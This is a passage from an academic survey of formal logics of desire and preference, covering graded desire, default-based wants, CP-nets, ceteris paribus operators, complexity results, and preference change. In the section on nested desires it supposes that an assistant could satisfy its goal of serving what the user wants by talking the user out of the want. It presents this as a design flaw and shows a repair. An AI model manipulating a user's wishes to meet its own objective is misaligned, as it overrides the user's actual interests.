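Dubois, Lorini and Prade propose a logic in which desires come in degrees and behave in nearly the opposite way to beliefs. They assign each outcome ω a degree of satisfaction δ(ω) between 0 and 1. The strength of a desire is its value in the least satisfying outcome that fulfils it:

Δ(φ) = the minimum of δ(ω) over the outcomes ω in which φ is true.

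Every outcome that makes "φ or ψ" true makes φ true or makes ψ true. The lowest satisfaction among these outcomes is therefore the lower of the minimums for φ and ψ, so Δ(φ ∨ ψ) = min(Δ(φ), Δ(ψ)). To desire "coffee or tea" to some degree, an agent must desire each to at least that degree. This fits the way people accept an offer of "coffee or tea" when they would be happy with either.

For belief, the rule applies to "and". In the theory that Dubois and colleagues use, called possibility theory, an agent's belief in "φ and ψ" is as strong as the weaker of its beliefs in φ and in ψ, because the conjunction fails if either part does. Suppose a person's desires for coffee and for tea have strengths 0.8 and 0.5, and so do their beliefs that a café has coffee and that it has tea:

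| Sentence | Strength of desire | Strength of belief |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| tea | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coffee or tea | 0.5 | at least 0.8 |
| coffee and tea | at least 0.8 | 0.5 |

The bottom left entry follows from the definition, even though few people want both drinks at once. Any outcome with both drinks is also an outcome with coffee, and every outcome with coffee has a satisfaction of at least 0.8. If having both would be unpleasant, the desire for coffee can't be as strong as 0.8. Dubois and colleagues stress that "desire" here means finding something satisfactory or having a taste for it. A person who would enjoy either drink need not have the goal of drinking both.

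In this logic, adding desires makes more outcomes satisfactory, whereas adding beliefs leaves fewer outcomes possible. An agent that desired both φ and ¬φ would find every outcome satisfactory. Dubois and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the desire for a tautology have strength 0, which means that at least one outcome gives no satisfaction at all. The desires for φ and ¬φ therefore can't both have a strength above 0. If a new desire would violate this requirement, the agent has to revise its desires, just as it revises its beliefs when a new one contradicts them. Their paper is mainly about how to carry out this revision.

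For the raincoat, the measure gives the opposite result from the desire operator. Let the four outcomes, from best to worst, have satisfactions 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| Sentence | Outcomes in which it is true | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| out of the rain | 1 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| in the rain | 1/3 and 0 | 0 |
| coat | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 |
| no coat | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| coat, in the rain | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| no coat, in the rain | 0 | 0 |

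The agent desires the coat because its worst outcome with a coat is better than its worst outcome without one. Boutilier's cautious agent chose the coat for the same reason. The measure also leads to the right choice once it rains. It does so on a dry day too if the agent includes what it knows in the sentences it compares, because being dry without a coat has strength 1 and being dry with one has 2/3.

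Graded desire also avoids the side-effect problem. Suppose a painless filling has satisfaction 0.9, a painful filling 0.4, no filling and no pain 0.2, and pain without a filling 0. The desire for a filling then has strength 0.4, the satisfaction of a painful filling. The desire for pain has strength 0, because the patient might get the pain without the filling.

In this logic, by contrast, someone who desires a filling to degree 0.4 must desire a filling together with anything else to at least that degree, including a filling on the day her house burns down. If the outcomes describe enough of the world, some outcome that satisfies any ordinary desire will be dreadful, and the strength of the desire falls to 0. Anyone applying the measure must therefore leave such cases out of the description, which again requires judging what is relevant.

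Dubois and colleagues support the minimum rule with a theorem about rankings of sentences by desirability. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Contradictions rank at the top, since no outcome fulfils them and so none can disappoint, and tautologies rank strictly below. Adding the same alternative to two sentences with "or" must also preserve their order. If tea is at least as desirable as coffee, then "tea or orange juice" must be at least as desirable as "coffee or orange juice". They prove that any numerical scale from 0 to 1 that agrees with such a ranking follows the minimum rule.

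The condition on "or" is enough to rule out Jeffrey's desirability, which averages over outcomes. Suppose tea is worth 2, coffee 1 and orange juice 0, and a café serves you exactly one of them, with chances of 10%, 50% and 40%. The average for "tea or orange juice" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, while for "coffee or orange juice" it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Tea is better than coffee, but the order reverses when orange juice is added to both, because you would probably get juice in the first case and coffee in the second.

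Schwarz, who also uses averages, reaches the opposite conclusion about desires with "or". In his example, someone is happy if only Fred or only Anna comes to a party (a value of 1 in each case), but not if both come (−3). The chance is 0.4 that only Fred comes, 0.4 that only Anna comes and 0.2 that both do. The average for "Fred or Anna comes" is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The average for "Fred comes" is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.6, or about −0.33, and the average for "Anna comes" is the same. If desiring something means giving it a positive value, this person desires that Fred or Anna come without desiring that Fred come or that Anna come.

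Under the minimum rule, the person does not desire that Fred or Anna come, because both might come. The two accounts seem to describe different attitudes that people call desire. Someone choosing from a menu wants to know which items they would be content with, while someone deciding whether to hope for a piece of news has to consider how things would probably turn out if it were true.

### Desires as defaults

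The logics discussed so far largely leave out how an agent gets from many conflicting desires to a few goals it can pursue. Thomason treats this as reasoning with exceptions. He starts with beliefs. In his example, a porch light was on when a father last looked, but he has since told his daughter to switch it off. His memory suggests that the light is still on, and his request suggests that it is now off. Each of these is a *prima facie* belief, which carries some weight but may be overridden. The daughter is reliable, so the father concludes, all things considered, that the light is off.

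Thomason finds the same structure in desires. A person may wish to take a long holiday and also to save money this year, but be unable to do both. He calls the prima facie desires "wishes" and those that remain once such conflicts are resolved "wants", which serve as goals.

To formalize this, Thomason uses the logic of defaults that Raymond Reiter developed for beliefs. A default is a rule of the form "if A, conclude C, unless something contradicts C". An *extension* is a set of conclusions that results from applying the defaults as far as possible without contradiction. When defaults conflict, there can be several extensions, depending on which defaults the agent applies. Thomason has one kind of default for beliefs and another for desires. A hiker might have these three:

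- belief: it will rain
- belief: if it rains, I'll get wet
- desire: if it rains, I won't get wet

If both kinds of default had equal priority, there would be one extension in which the hiker gets wet and another in which the hiker stays dry just because they want to. Thomason therefore doesn't let an agent apply a desire default that conflicts with its belief defaults. This leaves only the first extension, so the hiker expects to get wet.

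Now suppose the hiker, once wet, would like to change into dry clothes. Changing means walking home, which takes an extra two hours that the hiker would rather avoid. Thomason wants two extensions, one where the hiker changes and walks and another where the hiker stays wet and avoids the walk. In his text the second extension also contains changing clothes, which seems to be a slip. Treating the link between changing and walking as a firm belief instead of a default gives the intended pair, because refusing the walk then rules out changing. Thomason thinks the logic should only make the options clear, and leaves the choice between them to the agent or to numerical utilities.

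The raincoat agent can have three desire defaults: to be out of the rain, to wear a coat if it is in the rain, and to go without one if it is dry. Suppose it again has to go out under an overcast sky and has the belief default that such skies bring rain. The first desire conflicts with this belief, so the agent can't apply it. It can apply the second, so the only extension has rain and a coat. The desire to be out of the rain remains among its defaults and takes effect again if the agent learns that the day is dry.

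The extensions depend on how the desires are worded. If the third default were simply "no coat", the agent would have two extensions in the rain, one with a coat and one without. Unlike Boutilier's logic, Thomason's definitions do not make a more specific desire override a general one.

The difficulty is more serious if the agent knows nothing about the weather. No belief then conflicts with its desire to be out of the rain, so it concludes that the weather will be dry and leaves its coat at home. In Thomason's example of the same fault, an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and can have it only if the café has some, so it concludes that the café does. Giving beliefs priority over desires doesn't prevent these errors, because the agent has no belief about the weather or about what the café has.

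This is one of Thomason's reasons for combining the logic with planning. An agent should get what it wants through actions it can take, and wanting coffee doesn't mean the café has any. Similarly, the raincoat agent can't stop the rain, so a planner wouldn't assume the day will be dry just because the agent wants it to be.

### Goals from several sources

Other people's claims can also conflict with an agent's desires. Dignum and colleagues describe a software agent that has to buy one copy of a book as cheaply as possible. Through accidents, it has ordered the book from one shop for $40, won an auction for it at $35, and promised to buy it through a broker for $28. Its owner can spend at most $50. Cancelling the shop order may cost $10, defaulting on the auction would damage the agent's public reputation, and letting the broker down would cause only minor trouble.

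The broker is cheapest, at $38 including the cancellation fee. The penalties favour the shop, since it is the only seller that can charge for a broken agreement. But the agent also follows a norm that public commitments come first, which favours the auction. Dignum and colleagues keep desires, obligations and norms separate and use preference orderings to resolve conflicts between them, though they acknowledge that they can resolve only some simple cases. A single goal operator could represent only the result, because the K and D axioms rule out conflicting goals.

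Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, object that in most BDI models the designer fixes desires and intentions separately and checks only afterwards whether they fit together. They derive all these attitudes from ranked lists of acceptable outcomes. On Saturdays, Alice would most like to visit John, failing that to visit her parents, and failing that to watch a film at home. The attitudes differ in how much of the list they use:

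- Her *desires* are all the acceptable outcomes, and desires from different lists may conflict.
- Her *goal* is the best item on a list once she has settled any conflict with other lists.
- Her *intention* is the best item that doesn't conflict with her beliefs.
- Her *social intention* is the best item that also doesn't break a norm.

If Alice learns that John is away, her goal is still to visit him, but she intends to visit her parents. If John is at home but the law forbids visits, she again intends to visit her parents. For the raincoat agent, the list could be, in order, being dry without a coat, being dry with one, and being in the rain with one. When the agent believes that it is raining, its intention is the third item, but its goal is still to be dry without a coat.

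Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all these attitudes in time proportional to the size of the description. It is this fast only if the user has already ranked the alternatives and said which list prevails when two conflict. Suppose Alice has a second list, for when John is ill, whose first item is not visiting him. If he is ill and she can't decide which list matters more, neither list gives her a goal.

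## What "non-modal" means, and how far each approach can express the other

The usual label for Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's logic, and for CP-nets, is "non-modal", which sets them apart from logics with a desire operator. It can't mean that they do without possible worlds, because both rank outcomes, and an outcome is a possible world. The label runs together several questions:

- Is a preference a sentence of the formal language, or a claim about its sentences?
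- Can one preference contain another?
- Can a preference be true in one world and false in another?

| System | Form of a preference | Nesting | Can vary between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| relative desire, p ≥ q | claim about sentences | no | no |
| CP-nets | claim about sentences, in a table | no | no |
| von Wright's logic of 1963 | sentence | no | no |
| Boutilier's ideal preference | sentence | yes, but it adds nothing | no |
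| Boutilier's □ | sentence | yes | yes |
| desire operator, DES | sentence | yes | yes |

Any of these systems can represent several agents if each agent gets its own ranking or its own accessible worlds. But a single formula can mention what two agents want only if statements about preferences are sentences of the language.

### Why an ideal preference is the same at every world

Boutilier's logic CO is modal, since he defines ideal preference with the operators □ and ■. Van Benthem and colleagues know of no earlier treatment of preference in this style. The definition was

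I(B|A) = everywhere ¬A, or somewhere (A ∧ □(A → B)).

The part in brackets can be true at one world and false at another. With "somewhere" in front, the formula is true at every world if the model contains a world where the bracketed part is true, and false at every world otherwise. In the raincoat example, p means wearing the coat and q means standing in the rain. The bracketed part of I(p|q) is true at the outcome with rain and a coat, so "ideally a coat, given rain" is true at all four outcomes, including the dry ones. If the bracketed part were true at none of them, the statement would be false at all four. "Everywhere ¬A" also has the same value at every world.

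This is why nesting adds no expressive power. Let X be any ideal preference. If X is true, it is true in all the best C-worlds, so I(X|C) is true too. If X is false, no world satisfies it, so I(X|C) is true only if C is impossible. When X is the condition, I(B|X) is equivalent to "if X, then I(B)". Van Benthem and colleagues describe the same collapse for comparisons in which every world satisfying one proposition is better than every world satisfying another.

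The operator □ does not collapse in this way, because it covers only the worlds at least as good as the current one. A diamond meaning "in some strictly better world" does not collapse either. For example, "there is a better world with a coat, and from there a still better world without one" is true at both rainy outcomes, since dry with a coat is better than either of them and dry without a coat is better still. The same formula is false at both dry outcomes.

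Boutilier's definition also depends on his assumption that the preference order is complete. The earlier customer can't say whether the right parts a week late are better or worse than substitutes on time. If these are the only two outcomes, neither is beaten, so the definition would make "the right parts" ideal because of the first and "not the right parts" ideal because of the second. Van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy (2005), in *Preference logic, conditionals and solution concepts in games*, use a version for incomplete orders. It requires that for every A-world there is an A-world at least as good, and that B holds in this second world and in every A-world at least as good as it. Neither proposition is then ideal for this customer. A statement of this kind is also either true at every world or false at every world.

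### An operator that holds listed facts equal

CO has no operator for keeping other facts equal. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy add one by attaching a set of formulas Γ to the preference operator:

The formula ⟨Γ⟩≥a is true at a world w exactly when a is true at some world that is at least as good as w and agrees with w on every formula in Γ.

A strict version of the first operator requires a better world. A third operator, ⟨Γ⟩a, requires agreement on Γ but does not use the ranking. If Γ is empty, all worlds agree, so the first two operators become ordinary preference operators and ⟨Γ⟩a means that a is true in some world.

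These operators are useful for describing one outcome from several agents' points of view. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Van Benthem and colleagues express this by putting the other players' choices into Γ for each player and saying that no world that agrees with the current one on Γ is strictly better for that player.

Suppose Ann and Bob walk together in the rain. One umbrella shelters both, and each finds carrying one a nuisance but would rather carry it than get wet. The formula is true if exactly one of them brings an umbrella. It is false if both do, since either would be better off without one, and false if neither does, since either would be better off with one. The formula is therefore true at only two of the four worlds, although both people's rankings are the same at all four.

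### Translating a goal

The operator can express that an atom p is a goal in the all-else-equal sense:

everywhere (¬p → ⟨Γ⟩≥p), where Γ contains all the other atoms.

The formula means that for every world without p, some world with p agrees with it on Γ and is at least as good. If the model contains exactly one world for each assignment of truth values, each world without p has exactly one partner with p that agrees on all the other atoms, so the formula makes the same comparisons as the original definition.

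The raincoat ranking, from best to worst, was (1) dry without a coat, (2) dry with one, (3) in the rain with one, and (4) in the rain without one. The table gives the results for two choices of Γ.

| Candidate goal | Γ contains the other atom | Γ is empty |
|---|---|---|
| out of the rain | yes: 2 for 3, and 1 for 4 | yes |
| no coat | no: the partner of 3 is 4, which is worse | yes: 1 is at least as good as both 2 and 3 |
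| coat | no: the partner of 1 is 2, which is worse | no: nothing is as good as 1 |

The middle column gives the same results as the all-else-equal definition. The last column matches Boutilier's ideal preferences for this ranking, because when nothing is held fixed, the formula compares the best world where p is true with the best world where it is false. The same formula therefore covers both approaches here, and only the contents of Γ differ.

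The translation needs a repair if some combinations of truth values are impossible. A world without p might then have no partner, which makes the formula false, although the original definition simply skips that comparison. One can exempt such worlds by writing

everywhere ((¬p ∧ ⟨Γ⟩p) → ⟨Γ⟩≥p).

This version can also reproduce the odd framing from 1991, which added the attributes "dry with a coat" and "dry without one". When Γ contains these two, wearing the coat is a goal again. The logic allows a perverse choice of attributes, but the choice is now visible in the formula.

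Complex propositions raise another difficulty, since a world may have several partners and the original definition requires all of them to be at least as good. If the order is complete, one can express p ≥ q by denying that any world with p but not q has a strictly better partner with q but not p. But Doyle, Shoham and Wellman allow incomplete orders. For these, van Benthem and colleagues prove that their basic language, without Γ, cannot define "every q-world is at least as good as every p-world". Their proof compares a model containing one p-world and a better q-world with a model containing two unconnected copies of this pair. Every formula has the same value in both, but the quoted statement fails in the second model because each p-world is incomparable with the q-world of the other copy.

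The proof depends on duplicate worlds, meaning distinct worlds with the same assignment. If there are finitely many atoms and only one world per assignment, each world has a formula that is true only there, so a list of comparisons can express any ranking, complete or not.

### The cost of doing without Γ

If Γ is finite, the basic language can express everything the new operator can. One writes out every way in which the formulas in Γ could be true or false and treats each as a separate case. With only the rain in Γ, ⟨Γ⟩≥p becomes

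(q ∧ ♦(q ∧ p)) ∨ (¬q ∧ ♦(¬q ∧ p)),

where ♦ means "at some world at least as good". Ten formulas in Γ give 1,024 cases, so the list of cases grows as fast as the list of outcomes that compact languages are meant to avoid.

CO can express all-else-equal goals in the same way. If we fix the truth values of every atom except p, only two worlds remain, and the one with p is at least as good as the other exactly when the agent tolerates p given those values. So one goal corresponds to 2^n statements of toleration, one for each combination of truth values of the n other atoms. For "out of the rain", the two statements are that the agent tolerates dry weather given a coat and that it tolerates dry weather given no coat.

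Van Benthem and colleagues regard their reduction as mostly a technical device and prefer to keep Γ in view when reasoning, because this makes it clear when the set of fixed facts changes partway through an argument. In one of their examples, someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they have boots on. It seems to follow that they prefer a raincoat to an umbrella together with boots. But the new statement mentions boots, so von Wright's system no longer holds boots fixed. The preference must then also hold between a raincoat without boots and an umbrella with boots, and this person prefers the umbrella and boots.

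If Γ is infinite, no finite list of cases is enough. In July 2025, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed finding a complete set of axioms for arbitrary infinite sets as an open problem. This matters little for artificial agents, whose descriptions of the world are finite.

### One language for many preference languages

Most uses of preferences need neither nesting nor variation between worlds. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) therefore defines a logic whose sentences express preferences, but in which one preference statement cannot contain another. Its basic statement is "α over β, with F fixed", which means that every α-outcome is strictly better than every β-outcome that agrees with it on F. A weak version requires only "at least as good". One can negate these statements and join them with "and" and "or".

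The raincoat net becomes three statements: dry over rain with the coat fixed, rain with a coat over rain without one, and dry without a coat over dry with one. Bienvenu and colleagues also translate:

- TCP-nets, and the statements that hold "regardless of" some variables
- networks that compare bundles of goods
- ranked lists of goals, where higher goals take priority
- the comparisons of von Wright, of Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, and of Tan and Pearl

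Most of these translations are short. For ranked goals, the direct translation can grow exponentially if many goals share a rank. It also grows under the rule that counts how many goals of each rank an outcome satisfies, but adding new variables allows a short translation for that rule.

A user can combine these styles in a single description. In one example, a traveller prefers having both an outgoing and a return ticket to having neither, and prefers having neither to having just one. She wants a hotel room only if she has both tickets, but wants a certain book in any case. One statement can also express the house seller's preference for selling and buying over doing neither, which a CP-net could not express.

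With "or" and "not", one can describe the structure of someone's preferences. For example, one can say that a preference about the coat doesn't depend on the dog's fleas, without saying which way the preference goes, or that if a diner prefers mild curry to hot, they also prefer hot to very hot. The metalanguage of relative desire has no formal sentences for such claims, though its users can make them in English.

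With "or", this logic can also express Boutilier's ideal preferences, though Bienvenu and colleagues do not discuss this. If A is possible, I(B|A) holds exactly when some outcome with A and B is better than every outcome with A but without B. One can write this comparison for each candidate outcome with A and B, and join the comparisons with "or". For "ideally no coat", the first candidate, dry without a coat, is enough because it is better than both outcomes with a coat. In general, the list of candidates can again be as long as the list of outcomes.

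Comparing α with β directly also avoids a gap in the p-without-q test. For example, "I work hard and earn a lot" implies "I work hard", so the first can't be true without the second, and relative desire has nothing to compare. Bienvenu and colleagues report that Sven Ove Hansson proposed excluding the other proposition only where this leaves something possible. The comparison is then between working hard and earning a lot and working hard without earning a lot, which is presumably what the speaker meant.

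### How hard the reasoning is

The table shows how hard it is to check whether a set of statements is consistent, and whether it implies that one given outcome is better than another. A "no" answer to a co-NP problem is quick to verify. Solutions to NEXPTIME problems may be exponentially long.

| Language | Consistency | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| full logic of Bienvenu and colleagues | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
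| only "and", nothing held fixed, any sentences | co-NP-complete | NP-complete |
| only "and", nothing held fixed, conjunctions of literals | polynomial | polynomial |
| "and", "or" and "not", nothing held fixed, conjunctions of literals | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| van Benthem and colleagues' modal logic | at least NEXPTIME-hard | – |

The results for conjunctions of literals also assume that no background constraint rules out combinations of atoms.

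The first row also holds for von Wright's logic and for Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's. These logics are therefore no harder in the worst case than CP-nets with cycles, although they allow much more general statements. When only "and" joins the statements, comparing two outcomes again means finding a chain between them, and a program searching for it needs to store little more than the current link.

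If the statements hold nothing fixed, the program doesn't have to go through the outcomes. It can draw a graph with one point for each statement and an arrow from one statement to another if some outcome fits both the worse side of the first and the better side of the second. The statements are inconsistent exactly if a cycle of arrows includes a strict preference. Finding the arrows can still be hard if the statements contain complicated sentences. For example, a strict preference for φ over φ is consistent only if no outcome satisfies φ, and checking that is co-NP-complete.

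Bienvenu and colleagues prove the last row with a tiling problem. A short formula can describe a floor with 2^n rows and 2^n columns, using n atoms for the row number and n for the column number. With ten atoms for each number, the floor has over a million tiles. The formula also requires neighbouring tiles to match, so it is consistent exactly when the floor can be tiled. The difficulty comes from the operator for "all worlds that agree on Γ", which can be nested and can link one tile to the next. The proof does not use the preference order.

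### Obligations that hold all else equal

The distinction between having an operator and gaining anything by nesting it also matters in a more recent logic of obligation. In *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020), φ is permitted if making it true is at least as good as making it false, with the atoms not in φ held fixed, and obligatory if making it true is always strictly better. Permission is thus the all-else-equal notion of a goal, and obligation is a stronger version of a strict goal. Loreggia and colleagues write permission and obligation as the operators P and O.

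The truth of an obligation Oφ depends on comparing all pairs of worlds in the model, not on the world at which it is evaluated. Like an ideal preference, it is therefore true at every world or at none. Nesting gives an even stranger result than in CO. Because Oφ has the same truth value at every world, there is nothing to compare, so O(Oφ) and O(¬Oφ) are both true whether or not φ is obligatory.

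The logic does avoid Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. In Loreggia and colleagues' example, the best outcome is mailing the letter without burning it, followed by doing neither, doing both, and only burning it. Mailing is obligatory because it improves the outcome whether or not one burns the letter, but "mail or burn" is not obligatory because doing neither is better than only burning.

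Because the definition holds fixed the atoms that don't occur in φ, one sentence can be obligatory while an equivalent one is not. Suppose an agent ranks dry with a coat first, then rain with a coat, dry without one, and rain without one. "Dry" is obligatory, but "dry, with or without a coat" is not. The second sentence mentions the coat, so the coat can vary, and dry without a coat is worse than rain with one. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that this could suit a theory of commands. They also offer a variant that holds fixed the atoms on which φ does not depend, the same correction that Doyle, Shoham and Wellman made to von Wright.

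Another puzzle is the gentle murderer, in which you must not kill, but if you do kill, you must kill gently. The logic can express this consistently as a prohibition and a conditional obligation. A problem arises when we add the fact that you will kill. To derive the obligation to kill gently, Loreggia and colleagues treat killing as true in every world, which removes all worlds without killing. The prohibition then holds only because there are no such worlds left to compare, and for the same reason killing is also obligatory. As with Arabella's train ticket, it seems better to keep the ranking of all worlds and apply the facts separately.

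For rules about single atoms, Loreggia and colleagues translate the obligations into a CP-net with ties. In their example, a mayor requires a fence where there is a dog, forbids a fence where there is no dog, and allows cats. If no rule governs an atom, their procedure ties its two values, so having a dog ties with not having one. But the preference about fences depends on whether there is a dog, so this tie makes the net inconsistent, just as a tie between dry weather and rain did in the raincoat net. The net they draw avoids the problem by ranking no dog above a dog, a preference the mayor never expressed.

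### Wanting what someone else wants

Nesting is most useful when one agent's desires concern another's. Suppose an assistant wants its user to have coffee if the user wants coffee. With a desire operator for each agent, one could write

DES_assistant(DES_user(coffee) → coffee).

This is informative only if what the user wants varies between worlds. If the user had one fixed ranking across the model, the inner desire would be true everywhere or nowhere, and the assistant would simply want coffee served or have no wish about it. Van Benthem and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the ordering in preference logic could depend on the current world, as it does in the logic of conditionals, so that nested preferences would no longer collapse.

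An assistant can also do without nesting if the designer treats "the user wants coffee" as one more atom, w. A CP-net can then make w a parent of the drink, with coffee preferred if w is true and tea if it is false. The modal formula "if the user wants coffee, the user gets coffee" is true in any world where the user doesn't want coffee, so an assistant could fulfil its desire by talking the user out of wanting coffee. The CP-net row avoids this fault because it compares only outcomes with the same value of w, and so doesn't reward changing the user's mind. Putting DES_user(coffee) into Γ repairs the modal version in the same way.

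Extra atoms have no logical connection to each other, so the designer has to add a separate rule if wanting coffee with milk is supposed to imply wanting coffee. The number of possible wants also grows quickly, from 16 different propositions with two basic statements to 256 with three and 65,536 with four. Even without ties, a single variable for the user's whole ranking would need 24 values for the four raincoat outcomes and 40,320 for eight outcomes. Extra atoms are practical for an assistant that only needs to represent a few wants.

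### Being unsure what someone wants

A friend of the raincoat agent may not know whether it has the original ranking or that of the agent that loves its coat. Being out of the rain is a goal in both rankings, but wearing the coat is a goal only in the second. So the friend believes that the agent wants to be out of the rain, but has no settled belief about whether it wants to wear its coat.

A program can represent this with a list of two preference orders, or two CP-nets, and count a goal as believed if it is a goal in every order on the list. If the program also assigns probabilities to the two orders, it can weigh the risk of bringing the coat when the agent doesn't want it. None of this requires a modal operator. A single fixed ranking would not be enough, because it could only represent a friend who is right and certain about everything the agent wants.

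Some combinations of belief and preference don't need the list. Van Benthem and colleagues mention regret, in which someone prefers that something be the case but knows that it isn't. If one of an agent's goals is to stay dry and it knows it is in the rain, it regrets being in the rain. One ranking and one set of facts are enough to determine this.

Modal operators become more useful when beliefs concern other beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that its friend believes the agent wants the coat. With lists, the program needs a list of what the friend might believe, and each entry is itself a list of rankings. Each further level of belief adds another layer of lists. In a modal model, each world can determine what every agent wants and which worlds each agent considers possible. Formulas can then nest beliefs to any depth without a change to the model.

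### Preferences that change

Logicians began to study changes of preference in earnest in the 1990s and 2000s. Van Benthem wrote in *For Better or for Worse* (2008) that the subject had suddenly become "a live topic" around him in Amsterdam and Stanford. Some apparent changes of preference do not alter the ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre proposed that learning something one already expected should not change one's preferences. Boutilier's agent satisfies this principle. When the sky is overcast, it already expects rain and wants its coat, so its preferences stay the same when the rain starts.

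Other changes affect the ranking itself. The encyclopedia describes two operations that Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu studied in 2007:

- A *suggestion* of φ removes every judgement that a world without φ is at least as good as a world with φ.
- A *radical upgrade* with φ puts all worlds with φ above all worlds without it, and keeps the old order within each group.

Suppose someone suggests to the raincoat agent that it wear its coat. Before the suggestion, the best outcome was dry weather without a coat. That outcome is now incomparable with both outcomes in which the agent wears the coat, though it is still better than rain without a coat. The agent no longer prefers to leave the coat off in dry weather, but the coat has not become a goal. A radical upgrade produces the coat lover's ranking, in which the coat is a goal.

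Van Benthem and Liu give each operation its own operator, so that a formula can mean "after an upgrade with p, p is a goal". The operators make it easier to reason about a change in advance, but they don't let the language express anything new, because Van Benthem and Liu show how to rewrite such formulas without them.

Sometimes a new preference doesn't determine the new ranking. In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that one can make φ at least as good as ψ by moving either of them. Suppose the agent comes to prefer rain with a coat to being dry without one. It could move rain with a coat to the top, or move being dry without a coat down to third place. Hansson proposes keeping the new ranking as similar as possible to the old one. If similarity means reversing as few pairs as possible, the two options tie, because each reverses two pairs.

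The facts that count as equal can change as well. Van Benthem and colleagues call the current Γ an agenda and compare adding a formula to it with announcing that the formula is true. When Γ is empty, going without the coat is a goal. If someone announces that it is raining, only the two rainy worlds remain, and wearing the coat becomes a goal. If the agent instead adds "it is raining" to its agenda, all four worlds remain, but the agent stops comparing dry worlds with rainy ones, so neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal.

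A program can change its preferences by editing its data, without using any of these operators. In the raincoat net, the designer can replace "no coat over coat, given dry" with "coat over no coat, given dry". This makes the coat a goal, but it changes less than a radical upgrade, because the new net does not rank rain with a coat against dry weather without one.

Some edits require more than the ranking. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by a list of priorities, where the first priority that separates two outcomes decides between them. The list "be dry, then have a coat that suits the weather" gives the original raincoat ranking, and so does the list "be dry or have a coat on, then be dry, then be dry without a coat". If the agent deletes the top priority from the first list, rain with a coat ties with dry without one for first place. If it does the same to the second list, both rainy outcomes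 tie for last place.

Two agents with the same ranking can therefore disagree after giving up their most important reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Liu proved that the operations on rankings used in these logics cannot express deletion. A desire operator does not help if its meaning comes from the ranking alone. An agent that may have to give up a reason must store its reasons as well as the ranking they produce.
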